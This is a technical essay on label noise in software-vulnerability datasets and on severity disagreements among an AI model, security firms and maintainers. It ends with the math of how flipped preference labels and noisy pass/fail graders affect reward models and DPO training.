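Risse and colleagues report 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.96 on whether a function needs context. That kappa can't describe only the 151 vulnerable functions. Nearly every label there was "needs context", which would have pushed kappa close to zero. The figure fits if they counted all 300 functions, with those already judged secure as the other category. About half the functions would then be in each category, and:

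κ = (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96

The two found that every vulnerable function needed context, so the high kappa is weak evidence of how reliably they could tell functions that need context from functions that don't.

The 97% also depends on a strict standard. It is easy to imagine a caller that passes bad data to a C function, but much harder to show that such a caller is likely. An expert who sees a function copy unchecked input into a small block of memory has evidence of a vulnerability, but not proof. Experts who read single functions could therefore still do better than guessing, even though the function alone doesn't justify a plain label of "vulnerable" or "secure".

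Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In Liu and Böhme's tests, the first finding from their own tool was a false alarm for 13 of the 50 functions. In ten of those cases, the tool had correctly identified a condition that would make the function unsafe, but a caller or another function prevented that condition from occurring.

*VULCONTEXTBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding context, but tested a language model instead of experts. It used 111 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when given only the change, and in 75.1% when also given relevant code from elsewhere in the project. An annotator who already knew the flaw had chosen that code, so the selection hinted at where to look, which may account for some of the 48-point gain.

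Dataset builders rarely supply this context. Nong and colleagues examined 41 datasets of code samples and found that only three keep the code in the units people deploy.

### What a word counter can score

Some detectors score well on single functions, which is puzzling if single functions contain too little information. Risse and colleagues suspected that detectors exploit accidental clues. They trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word occurred in a function, not word order or code structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

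They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. A perfect score is 100%. For comparison, the last column below gives the F1 of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable labels in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts only | Flag everything |
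|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The most striking result is on BigVul, where word counts alone gave an F1 of 86%, even though they can't show whether a caller checks for zero. Duplicated functions may help to explain this, since an earlier audit found many in such datasets. The Devign score is much weaker evidence, because flagging every function would have scored higher. Accuracy is more informative on Devign, where word counts reached 63% and the best detector 68%, against 52% for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the detector must have used something else, either a subtler shortcut or real signs of danger.

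Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't prove that published detectors rely on such clues. Even so, a detector's high score on BigVul isn't evidence that the labels follow from the code.

### Labels that no expert gave

Many of the labels were also wrong. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each dataset and confirmed the label for 47 in Devign, 39 in BigVul and 65 in DiverseVul. Across the three datasets, they rejected 146 labels and could not decide on three.

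These failures are not evidence that experts are unreliable, because scripts had assigned the labels to every function that a security fix changed. The researchers traced the 146 wrong labels to three causes:

- In 71 cases, a developer had changed the function only to fit in with the real repair. To fix an overflow, for instance, a developer may add a size value to one function and then have to edit every function that calls it.
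- In 41 cases, the script had picked the wrong change to begin with. Most of these were in Devign, whose builders searched developers' notes for security-related words.
- In 34 cases, the developer had made an unrelated edit at the same time, such as removing spaces or adding comments.

The scripts' labels differed from the researchers' final labels on 49% of the functions that the researchers could decide. The researchers disagreed on 18%, so if each dispute was settled in favour of one of them, their own labels differed from the final ones an average of about 9% of the time. The gap is large, although the comparison favours the researchers because they set the final labels.

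Audits of the same dataset can also report different error rates. An earlier audit led by Croft, who also led the Mozilla severity study, found at least 20% of labels inaccurate in Devign and 45.7% in BigVul. Risse and colleagues' figures are 53% (including three undecided cases) and 61%. They suggest two reasons for the gap on Devign, neither of which requires the auditors to have disagreed about any line of code. First, they write, Croft's team assessed both "vulnerable" and "secure" labels, and "secure" labels are more often right. If all of Devign's "secure" labels were right, 47% accuracy on the "vulnerable" ones would give about 75% overall, close to the 80% that Croft's team found. Second, Croft's team accepted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function, whereas Risse and colleagues counted only the function that contained the flaw.

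Newer data has similar problems. Liu and Böhme started from vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. They kept a function only if the fix changed no other function or if the CVE description pointed to it. They then checked 60 of the remaining functions by hand and discarded 10 (17%) that did not contain the flaw.

Li and colleagues checked a different kind of label, which identifies the change that introduced a vulnerability, and accepted only 111 of 307 candidates. The most common problem was that the label identified the last change to a line, even if that change had only reformatted it. Not all of the 196 rejected candidates were errors, because Li and colleagues also rejected changes that created a flaw when attackers could not yet reach it.

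A dataset's labels can be described as reviewed by security experts even if the experts didn't look closely at the code. In Lee and colleagues' study, three experts spent three weeks reviewing 17,907 training snippets that static analyzers had flagged and repairing the insecure ones. If each worked 40 hours a week and no two read the same snippet, they had about 72 seconds per snippet, including repairs. Risse and colleagues spent at least 25 times as long on each function.

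### When the whole project is not enough

Giving experts access to the rest of the project would settle many of these cases, but not all. *MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16.7% of the CVEs in MegaVul, a large dataset built from patches, include "undecidable" patches. These fix flaws that a reader could hardly recognise in the original code, even with the rest of the project available.

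Their system uses language models to do what an expert would do. It discards patches unrelated to security, then searches the project for code that explains the flaw. In 89% of cases it needed more than one extra piece of code, and the average was 3.43. Among the cases where it could not find the cause of the flaw, the researchers classified more than 80% as undecidable.

The 16.7% is much lower than the 97% that Risse and colleagues found for isolated functions. The datasets and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that most of the missing information is somewhere in the project, where a developer could retrieve it for the raters. Both figures could be inaccurate. An experienced auditor might find a cause that a model missed, but a reviewer looking for unknown flaws wouldn't have the patch that guided the system.

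The cases that remain need different kinds of outside knowledge:

- **How the system behaves when it runs.** The code behind CVE-2022-20500 followed normal Java practice by passing an error up to its caller. On a real device, the error could trap the system in an endless cycle of restarts.
- **The developers' own rules.** The fix for CVE-2019-14837 removed a line that gave certain accounts a made-up email address. The line looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that those accounts should have no address.
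- **Documents outside the project.** The fix for CVE-2023-45871 checks a setting on a network device. Only someone who knows the device can see why the check matters.

Liu and Böhme describe CVE-2026-32761, in which users who were not allowed to download a file could still share it. Whether that is a vulnerability depends on the application's policy. An expert could learn some of that policy from a manual or by asking the developers. Two reviewers who assume different policies will disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong from the code.

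Other cases may have no answer. One patch in Devign adds a boundary check before a call to another function. Gao and colleagues say it may fix a hidden vulnerability or may only be a precaution, and that experts question why the check isn't inside the called function. Gao and colleagues also count as undecidable some patches that were never clearly about security. In one example, the developers had described the issues as "quirks of the current implementation". The developers seem to have decided that the code was not vulnerable, while the dataset recorded the opposite, so this case may not be undecidable.

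### A test for sorting disagreements

When two reviewers disagree, for example about whether the TensorFlow function is secure, a developer can work out why by changing one thing at a time.

1. **Check for error.** Ask each reviewer separately to write down the attack, or the reason why there is none, and to reread the code. If one of them had overlooked the division and now changes the label, the cause was a mistake.
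2. **Check the definition.** Replace "Is this function secure?" with a precise question, such as "Can someone outside the program make this function crash?" If the reviewers now give the same answer, they had been using different definitions. One may have meant that a function should always check its own inputs.
3. **Check the context.** Show both reviewers the code that calls the function. If they now agree, they had been guessing about the callers. If the code doesn't settle the matter, add the developers' policy or the relevant manual. If that fails too, "undecidable" is a more honest label than either answer.
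4. **Check for strictness.** If the reviewers still disagree, compare their labels on many other functions, because a single function can't show whether one of them is regularly stricter.

The definition of "vulnerable" has to come before the context because it determines which context matters. For example, a reviewer asked only whether a function checks its own inputs doesn't need to see the function's callers.

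Reviewers should not see each other's labels during the test. Risse and colleagues resolved their disagreements through discussion, as many teams do, but the final label then doesn't show whether a reviewer noticed a mistake, accepted the other's definition or simply gave way.

The test also needs a comparison group, because the repeated severity ratings in Wunder and colleagues' survey suggest that people change their minds without new information. Some reviewers should receive an irrelevant file instead of the callers. If they change their labels as often as the reviewers who saw the callers, the callers were not the information that reviewers lacked.

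A developer needs to know which change each function came from to carry out the third step. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul record this, so the developer can retrieve the callers. The published version of ReVeal, which 22 of the 81 surveyed papers used, lacks this information, so Risse and colleagues had to leave the dataset out of their study.

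## Why models, outside reviewers and maintainers rate the same finding differently

Most of the raters compared so far had the same job and still disagreed. But in 2026, as AI tools began to find flaws in bulk, many flaws received ratings from the model that found the flaw, an outside reviewer who checked it, and the maintainer who had to fix it. The maintainer's rating was usually the lowest.

### How one finding gets three ratings

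The largest public record of such ratings is Anthropic's dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). During its first analysis, Claude rates each finding's severity from low to critical. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. The maintainer can add a third rating, typically in a published advisory (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

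Many findings skip the second step. Anthropic sends some straight to maintainers, for example when they ask for unchecked findings. The dashboard gave these counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by a security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by the firm | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
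| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 63% of the reports without a firm checking them first, and most valid findings had not reached a maintainer through the firms.

### Five comparisons, five samples

The first figures appeared in April, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of Claude's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for review, so the sample was not typical of Claude's findings.

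Agreement on severity appeared lower in a larger sample in May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Reviewers can have matched Claude's exact severity on at most 69% of the valid findings, because they rated the other 31% below high.

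Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) covers 27 findings that had received CVEs by late May. Claude had rated 23 of them high or critical, while maintainers and independent CVSS scorers gave 17 those ratings. The ratings differed on 14 findings, and Claude's was higher on 13 of them. If either rating were equally likely to be the higher one, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 550 times.

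In September, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, but there must be at least 117 to produce both percentages.

The November dashboard again compares Claude with the firms, this time on 1,868 findings:

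| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude: high | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude: medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Claude: low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

They agreed exactly on 88.0% and within one band on 97.9%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.78.

The sample explains much of this apparent confirmation of the April result. The table includes only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. A finding that a firm lowers to medium is therefore less likely to appear. By May, reviewers had declined to confirm 493 valid findings as high or critical. The November table has only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated lower, so at least 436 of the 493 are missing or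 have new ratings. Adding 436 such findings would reduce exact agreement to 71%, though the ledger also omits findings on which Claude and the firms agreed.

Selection can also make Claude look more severe than it is. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes tests in which the model gave different severity rankings for the same prompt, so each rating depends partly on chance. The findings that a noisy rater calls critical will include many that it rated too high by chance, so a second rating will be lower on average, even if the first rater overrates and underrates equally often. The table fits this pattern, since firms lowered 44% of Claude's critical ratings but raised 42 of the 44 medium or low ratings they changed. The ledger's bias toward severe findings would have a similar effect.

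### A rough three-way comparison

Anthropic's table leaves out maintainers, and Garrity's comparison leaves out the firms. Combining them gives a rough idea of where the firms stand. In the November table, firms put 96.0% of Claude's high or critical findings in those two bands, and 8.7% of the rest. If they treated the findings in Garrity's sample the same way, their share of high or critical ratings would be:

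0.915 × 0.960 + 0.085 × 0.087 = 0.89

But many findings that maintainers rated may never have gone to a firm. For those, the May results may better indicate what a firm would have said. Using 68.9% instead of 96.0% lowers the estimate to 64%.

| Rater | Share rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Claude | 91.5% |
| Security firms (estimated) | 64% to 89% |
| Maintainers | 51.3% |

Maintainers give the lowest ratings in either case. It is unclear from the estimate whether ratings drop more between Claude and the firms or between the firms and the maintainers. Anthropic says the firms rate lower than Claude because they consider project-specific severity rules, which Claude can't see. If the higher estimate is right, the firms make little use of those rules.

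### Whether the reviewers saw Claude's rating

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Claude's severity rating is on the report before outside firms review it. Anthropic describes the firms as "re-assessing" that rating, and its descriptions of the process don't mention hiding it from them, so the firms' ratings can't count as independent.

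The firms agreed with Claude far more often than raters agreed with each other in Wunder and colleagues' survey, where the average was 41%. Anchoring could explain the difference, but the firms also had the code and reproduced the flaws, unlike the survey participants. The firms rated 65% of the findings in the table high, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Anthropic could test for anchoring by removing Claude's rating from a random half of the reports.

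If reviewers tend to keep the model's rating, a model trained on their labels is partly learning from its own earlier ratings, even though the labels are credited to a security firm.

Maintainers can see a rating and still reject it, as the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, did in November. Temporal probably rated a flaw in Temporal Server independently of Anthropic, because it published the flaw on 1 April and Anthropic sent its report on 8 May. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, lists this flaw among several that seem to have been patched before Anthropic reported them.

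### What Temporal and MinIO knew

Temporal Server runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows. Teams or customers who share a cluster of servers have separate areas, called namespaces, and a user in one should not be able to act on workflows in another. Claude's report in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) describes a flaw in a function that acts on many workflows at once. A request to this function names the namespace in two fields. The server checks one field but uses the other, so an internal service with administrator rights carries out the request even if it targets somebody else's namespace.

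Claude found the vulnerability by reading the code, without reproducing the attack, and rated this finding critical. Temporal scored it 2.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, which is low.

Claude found a flaw in MinIO, a system for storing files across many servers. One of the functions MinIO's servers use to communicate with one another accepts file paths containing `../`, which lead out of the storage folders and let a caller read other files on the machine. According to Help Net Security, Claude rated the flaw critical, the outside firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium.

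The advisories contain the facts that pulled the ratings down:

| | Temporal | MinIO |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker already needs | Permission to write in a namespace on the same cluster | The root token for the whole cluster |
| Other conditions | Internal components with rights across namespaces; the victim's workflow IDs | None in the CVSS answers |
| What the attacker gains | Can signal, reset or delete workflows | Can read files |
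| Claude's rating | Critical | Critical |
| Security firm's rating | None | High |
| Maintainer's rating | Low | Medium |

OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), a record in an open vulnerability database, lists the required role and the need to know or guess workflow IDs. Claude's report mentions neither. It does describe the internal service, but source code can't show how many customers run it. Help Net Security writes that the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential. But according to the NVD, the server's own components hold the extra rights and the attacker needs only an ordinary role, which makes the attack easier than Help Net Security's account suggests.

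Temporal's low rating is also open to question. The flaw affected Temporal Cloud, the company's hosted service, when the attacker and the victim were on the same part of the infrastructure. The need for an account in a neighbouring namespace is a weaker barrier in a hosted service, where strangers may hold such accounts, than inside one company, where only colleagues do.

For MinIO, one answer accounts for much of the difference. The NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* states that the caller must hold the cluster's root token. The NVD's CVSS 3.1 answers, which SUSE reproduces, are the same as those for the hypothetical invoice flaw, except that Privileges Required is High instead of Low:

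| Privileges Required | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| High (root token) | 4.9 | Medium |
| Low (ordinary account) | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | 7.5 | High |

Overlooking the token could turn a medium flaw into a high one, but not into a critical one, because under CVSS 3.1 a flaw that only lets an attacker read data can't score above 8.6. Claude may have assumed that an attacker could use the stolen files to take over the system, or it may not have followed CVSS at all. Garrity criticises Anthropic for not publishing the answers behind its ratings, which could help show what happened here.

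Deployment can also make the MinIO flaw worse. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, MinIO's official container image historically ran with full administrator rights. An attacker could then read any file on the host, including password files and access tokens for other systems. The firm's high rating would be reasonable for users of that image. Anthropic has since marked its own report as withdrawn in *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), without giving a reason, but the public advisory has not been withdrawn.

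### A true positive that nobody will fix

Raters can also agree on every fact about a flaw and still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Anthropic's true positive rate includes findings marked "won't fix", which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because ordinary use never reaches the code or because the attack falls outside the project's threat model (the attackers and attacks it defends against). A firm checks whether the code misbehaves as the report describes, while a maintainer also considers whether the project ever promised to prevent that behavior.

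curl shows how far apart the answers can be. Its code runs in more than twenty billion installations. In May, its lead developer described a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. It called another "just a bug". The other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, so the team counted them as false positives. Someone who read only the code could reasonably have called them flaws.

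In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Stenberg says that 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems. The same maintainers' verdicts give the service a precision of 91% if a true positive is any real defect, and 11% if it has to be a vulnerability by curl's standards. The first figure is close to the rates that Anthropic reports for its firms' reviews.

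Neither figure applies to software in general. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry attributed the May result to curl's strong security. The flaws left in such thoroughly searched code are likely to be minor or borderline, and the definition of a vulnerability matters most for those flaws.

Garrity offers another reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate. In September, the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than curl's verdicts because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when somebody edits its details, neither of which means the bug isn't real.

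### Human outsiders rate curl's flaws higher too

Outside reviewers, like models, sometimes rate a flaw as more severe than its maintainers do. AISLE, an AI security company, discovered CVE-2026-10536, a curl flaw in which the program keeps using memory after releasing it. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) explains that this happens only if an application uses one of two "extremely rarely used" options and then resets and closes the connection object in a certain order. Penligent's comparison lists ratings of low from curl, 4.7 (moderate) from Red Hat and 9.8 (critical) from CISA.

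CVSS 3.1 gives a score of 9.8 to an attack that works over the network, needs no special conditions, account or action by a victim, and does the greatest possible damage within one system. Someone who knows only the type of flaw could reasonably guess 9.8, but that score is hard to justify when the attack depends on options almost nobody uses.

curl doesn't publish CVSS scores. Stenberg argues that the system works at best when the rater knows how people use the product, which nobody can know for a library in billions of devices. The CVE system lets CISA fill in missing scores, and heise's *Vulnerability assessment* notes that it may do so without consulting the project. In December 2024, curl announced a flaw as low. CISA added a score within days, and security websites reported a critical flaw in curl. CISA later corrected the score, but a dataset built in between would have kept the wrong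 one.

### Reasons to rate too low or too high

Maintainers know more about their projects than outsiders do, but they also have reasons to give low ratings. Each accepted vulnerability in curl needs a CVE and an advisory as well as a fix. Stenberg says his team is close to its limit and is raising the threshold for a "low" severity rating, so some reports that once counted as vulnerabilities now count as bugs. In a post from autumn 2026 collected with *Scrutinize our assessments*, he writes that he intends to decline more reports that don't hurt users. He regards this as refusing "silliness", but it also means a maintainer's label can depend on how busy the maintainer is.

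Anthropic's disclosure rules will also give maintainers an incentive to rate flaws lower. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which takes effect in January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45. It will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating if the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high will usually gain 15 days before details are shared.

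Finders have the opposite incentive. A severe flaw brings them more attention, and for Anthropic it also advertises the model. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. The security firms have less at stake in any single rating, but they work for Anthropic under contract.

Maintainers face some checks. If curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, somebody can appeal and have another organisation assign one. Since 26 October, curl has also handled reports of low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can challenge its verdict. The appeals process limits outright denials, but it does little about a rating that is one severity band too low.

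curl also doesn't rate everything low. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file with curl. The team confirmed it within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks. It chose high over critical because a successful attack requires, among other things, an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory. This doesn't look lenient. With Attack Complexity set to High and the worst answers for impact, CVSS 3.1 gives 8.1, or 7.5 if the upload counts as user interaction. Both scores are high.

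Maintainers don't always give lower ratings than outsiders. In Croft and colleagues' study, Mozilla's security team often rated Firefox flaws higher than the NVD did. Incentives alone can't explain that pattern, and having an incentive doesn't prove that it affected any particular rating.

To help separate incentives from knowledge, researchers could give independent reviewers the code, the project's documentation and its threat model, but none of the existing ratings. If these reviewers agreed with the maintainer, the earlier outsiders probably lacked information. If their ratings were closer to the finder's, the maintainer's rating would need another explanation, such as incentives.

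### Whose judgement a code model should learn

Which rating to train on depends on what the model is for. A model that writes code usually has no information about where people will run it, so it should avoid flaws that would be dangerous in some plausible setting. A maintainer's decision not to issue a CVE is a poor label for this purpose. The 36 findings that curl's maintainers called "just bugs" were still defects worth fixing. If a dataset marks that code "secure" and nothing else, a model may learn that such bugs are acceptable. Security firms' judgments of whether the code really misbehaves are more useful here.

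A model that triages reports for a project has to predict what the maintainer will accept. It should learn from maintainers' decisions, but only if it also has the information they use. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". Some of that context is written down. curl's documentation covered three of the five findings in May, and its maintainers often compare new reports with their recent decisions. Without such material, the training data would label similar code as a vulnerability in one project and a bug in another without explaining why.

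No single rater's severity label is right for every user. The same flaw in Temporal can pose a different risk to a company that runs it for its own staff than to a customer of Temporal Cloud. A model could instead learn to identify the facts that affect severity, such as which privileges an attacker needs and which settings expose the flaw, and then rate the flaw for a particular deployment.

Averaging across roles would lose these distinctions. Claude rated the finding critical and Temporal rated it low, so the average would be around medium or high, which neither of them gave. If a dataset records who gave each rating, its users can choose the role they need or model the raters separately. They also need the date of each rating and the standard that applied at the time, since a report that curl accepted as a low-severity vulnerability in May might have been classed as just a bug by November.

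## What inconsistent labels do to reward models and preference data

Security experts often disagree, so a developer might conclude that their labels are a poor training signal. The reasoning is that where experts disagree, some of their labels are wrong, and wrong labels distort the reward that a model learns from.

Raters agree more on some questions than on others. Kappa was 0.36 for the RiskyPy labels but 0.96 where raters worked through a fixed checklist.

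The second premise holds only if the raters answered the same question and that question has one right answer. A finder who calls a flaw in curl a real defect and a maintainer who calls it "just a bug" can both be right.

Another exception occurs when raters see context that the reward model doesn't. Suppose raters read the code that calls each function in a near-identical group, and correctly label 60% of the functions vulnerable and the rest safe. A reward model that sees only the functions is right to predict a 60% chance of a vulnerability in each, even though its training labels seem to contradict one another.

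Whether wrong labels spoil the reward depends mainly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern in the code.

### Random flips in preference pairs

The usual formula for turning the difference between two answers' scores into a preference is the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the model puts that difference, or margin, at:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

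*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adds errors to this model by assuming that each label flips at random with the same probability, ε. The dataset then shows A as the winner if the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped.

Observed p = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as the label-flip rate ε is below 0.5, the observed preference probability is above 0.5 exactly when the true one is, so a reward model with enough data will still rank the two answers correctly. At ε = 0.5, either answer is equally likely to be labeled as better, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

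Inconsistent labels distort the size of the reward margin more than the order of the two responses. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the observed preference for A can't exceed 1 − ε, even if every careful rater would prefer A, so the margin learned from that pair can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This example uses a pair on which 95% of careful raters would choose the same answer, and an ε of 0.22. The RiskyPy annotators would have had this error rate if their errors had been symmetric and independent, which they probably weren't. The rate also applies to single programs rather than pairs, so it is only an illustration.

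| | No flips | 22% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Observed preference | 0.95 | 0.22 + 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.752 |
| Learned margin | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 | ln(0.752/0.248) = 1.11 |
| Highest possible margin | No limit | ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 |

A pair with a true margin of 6 would get a learned margin of 1.26, hardly more than the 1.11 in the table. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but its scores barely separate a clear advantage from an overwhelming one. If a developer adds the security score to a score for working code, a catastrophic flaw may lower the total little more than a moderate one does, and a small gain in functionality could outweigh either.

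The limit applies to each pair separately. If A beats B and B beats C, each with a learned margin of 1.11, then A's score is 2.22 above C's, but the labels on A and C can support a margin of at most 1.27. No three scores fit all the labels, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

More data can make up for randomly flipped labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Keeping the same bound at ε = 0.22 therefore takes 1/0.56², or about 3.2, times as many pairs as with no flips.

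Clear-cut pairs cost more than that. The number of labels needed to estimate a pair's margin with the same precision, if ε is known, rises by:

Observed p × (1 − observed p) / [(1 − 2ε)² × p × (1 − p)]

For the 95% pair, this ratio is 0.186/0.0149, or about 12.5. Flips raise the share of labels favouring the worse answer from one in 20 to one in four, and 84% of the labels favouring it are then errors. The reward model therefore needs many more labels to learn how rare real dissent is.

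### Training on pairs that may be wrong

Developers can train the code model directly on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO computes the margin by comparing how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is high when the margin favours the answer labelled worse.

One remedy for flips, conservative DPO, mixes in some of the loss for the reversed label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this biases the result, and subtract the reversed loss instead:

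Robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

If 22% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.22), the corrected loss is 1.39 times the ordinary loss minus 0.39 times the loss with the label reversed. Its average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels. The developer has to know ε, or try several values and keep the one that works best.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested several such methods in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They reversed up to 30% of the labels on 19,852 pairs of general chat answers and trained a small language model on the result. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

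| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even though Luo and colleagues supplied the true flip rate. PLC-DPO and their own method, RW-DPO, which both use the model's margins to estimate which labels are wrong, lost no performance.

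It is less clear that the methods helped by finding wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO did just as well, although its corrections were no more likely than random picks to fall on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no flipped labels, so some of their advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from errors already in the original data.

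Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even the best possible test that knows the true margin misjudges whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|margin|). That is 5% for the 95% pair but 40% for a pair on which careful raters would split 60 to 40. Security experts presumably make most of their contradictory choices on close pairs, where errors are hardest for an algorithm to detect.

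Labeling errors are also unlikely to be equally common across security topics. A rater who knows web flaws well may often misjudge cryptography. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for this by giving each preference pair its own probability that the label is flipped. A pair with a probability of one half has no influence on training, and a pair above one half trains the model toward the response its label rejected.

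Correcting for flipped labels can work only as well as the estimates of the flip probabilities. In simulations, Luo and colleagues made the flips depend on a feature unrelated to which answer was better. Ordinary DPO's error in the direction of the learned preferences was 0.59, compared with 0.38 under random flips. The best correction reduced it only to 0.57, whereas training on the correct labels gave 0.15. Methods that cope well with random flips may therefore do little against a bias that many raters share.

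### Constant errors in a pass or fail reward

Other developers train with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model writes several answers to each request, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Let r be 1 for secure code and 0 for insecure code. A grader with false-pass rate α accepts that share of insecure code, and one with false-fail rate β rejects that share of secure code. The expected reward is:

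(1 − β)r + α(1 − r) = α + (1 − α − β)r

If labelers mark insecure code as secure at rate α and secure code as insecure at rate β, an answer's expected reward is α plus its true reward (1 if secure, 0 if not) multiplied by 1 − α − β, a quantity known as J. Every answer gets the same added α, so it disappears when training subtracts the group's average. If both error rates are 0.22, J is 0.56, and secure code still earns more than insecure code on average, but the gap is 56% of what it would be with correct labels.

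Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of J determines what the model learns. If J is positive, bad answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model learns to give bad answers. They also trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward and found the same turning point at zero.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, constant errors slow learning but do not change where it ends, though real training stops before that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives their results for a J of 0.3. The model solved 20.8% of the tasks with a correct reward, 16.0% when the errors were mostly false fails, and 14.6% when they were mostly false passes.

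Rad and colleagues' formulas may explain why false passes did more damage. Training usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so the effective gap between good and bad answers is J divided by that standard deviation. If 15% of answers are good and J is 0.3, the gap is 1.45 when all errors are false fails and 0.69 when all are false passes, because there are so many bad answers that false passes add more noise. If 85% of answers are good, the figures swap. By this reasoning, a model that already writes mostly secure code would learn more slowly from an overstrict rater than from a lenient one, if the errors were random.

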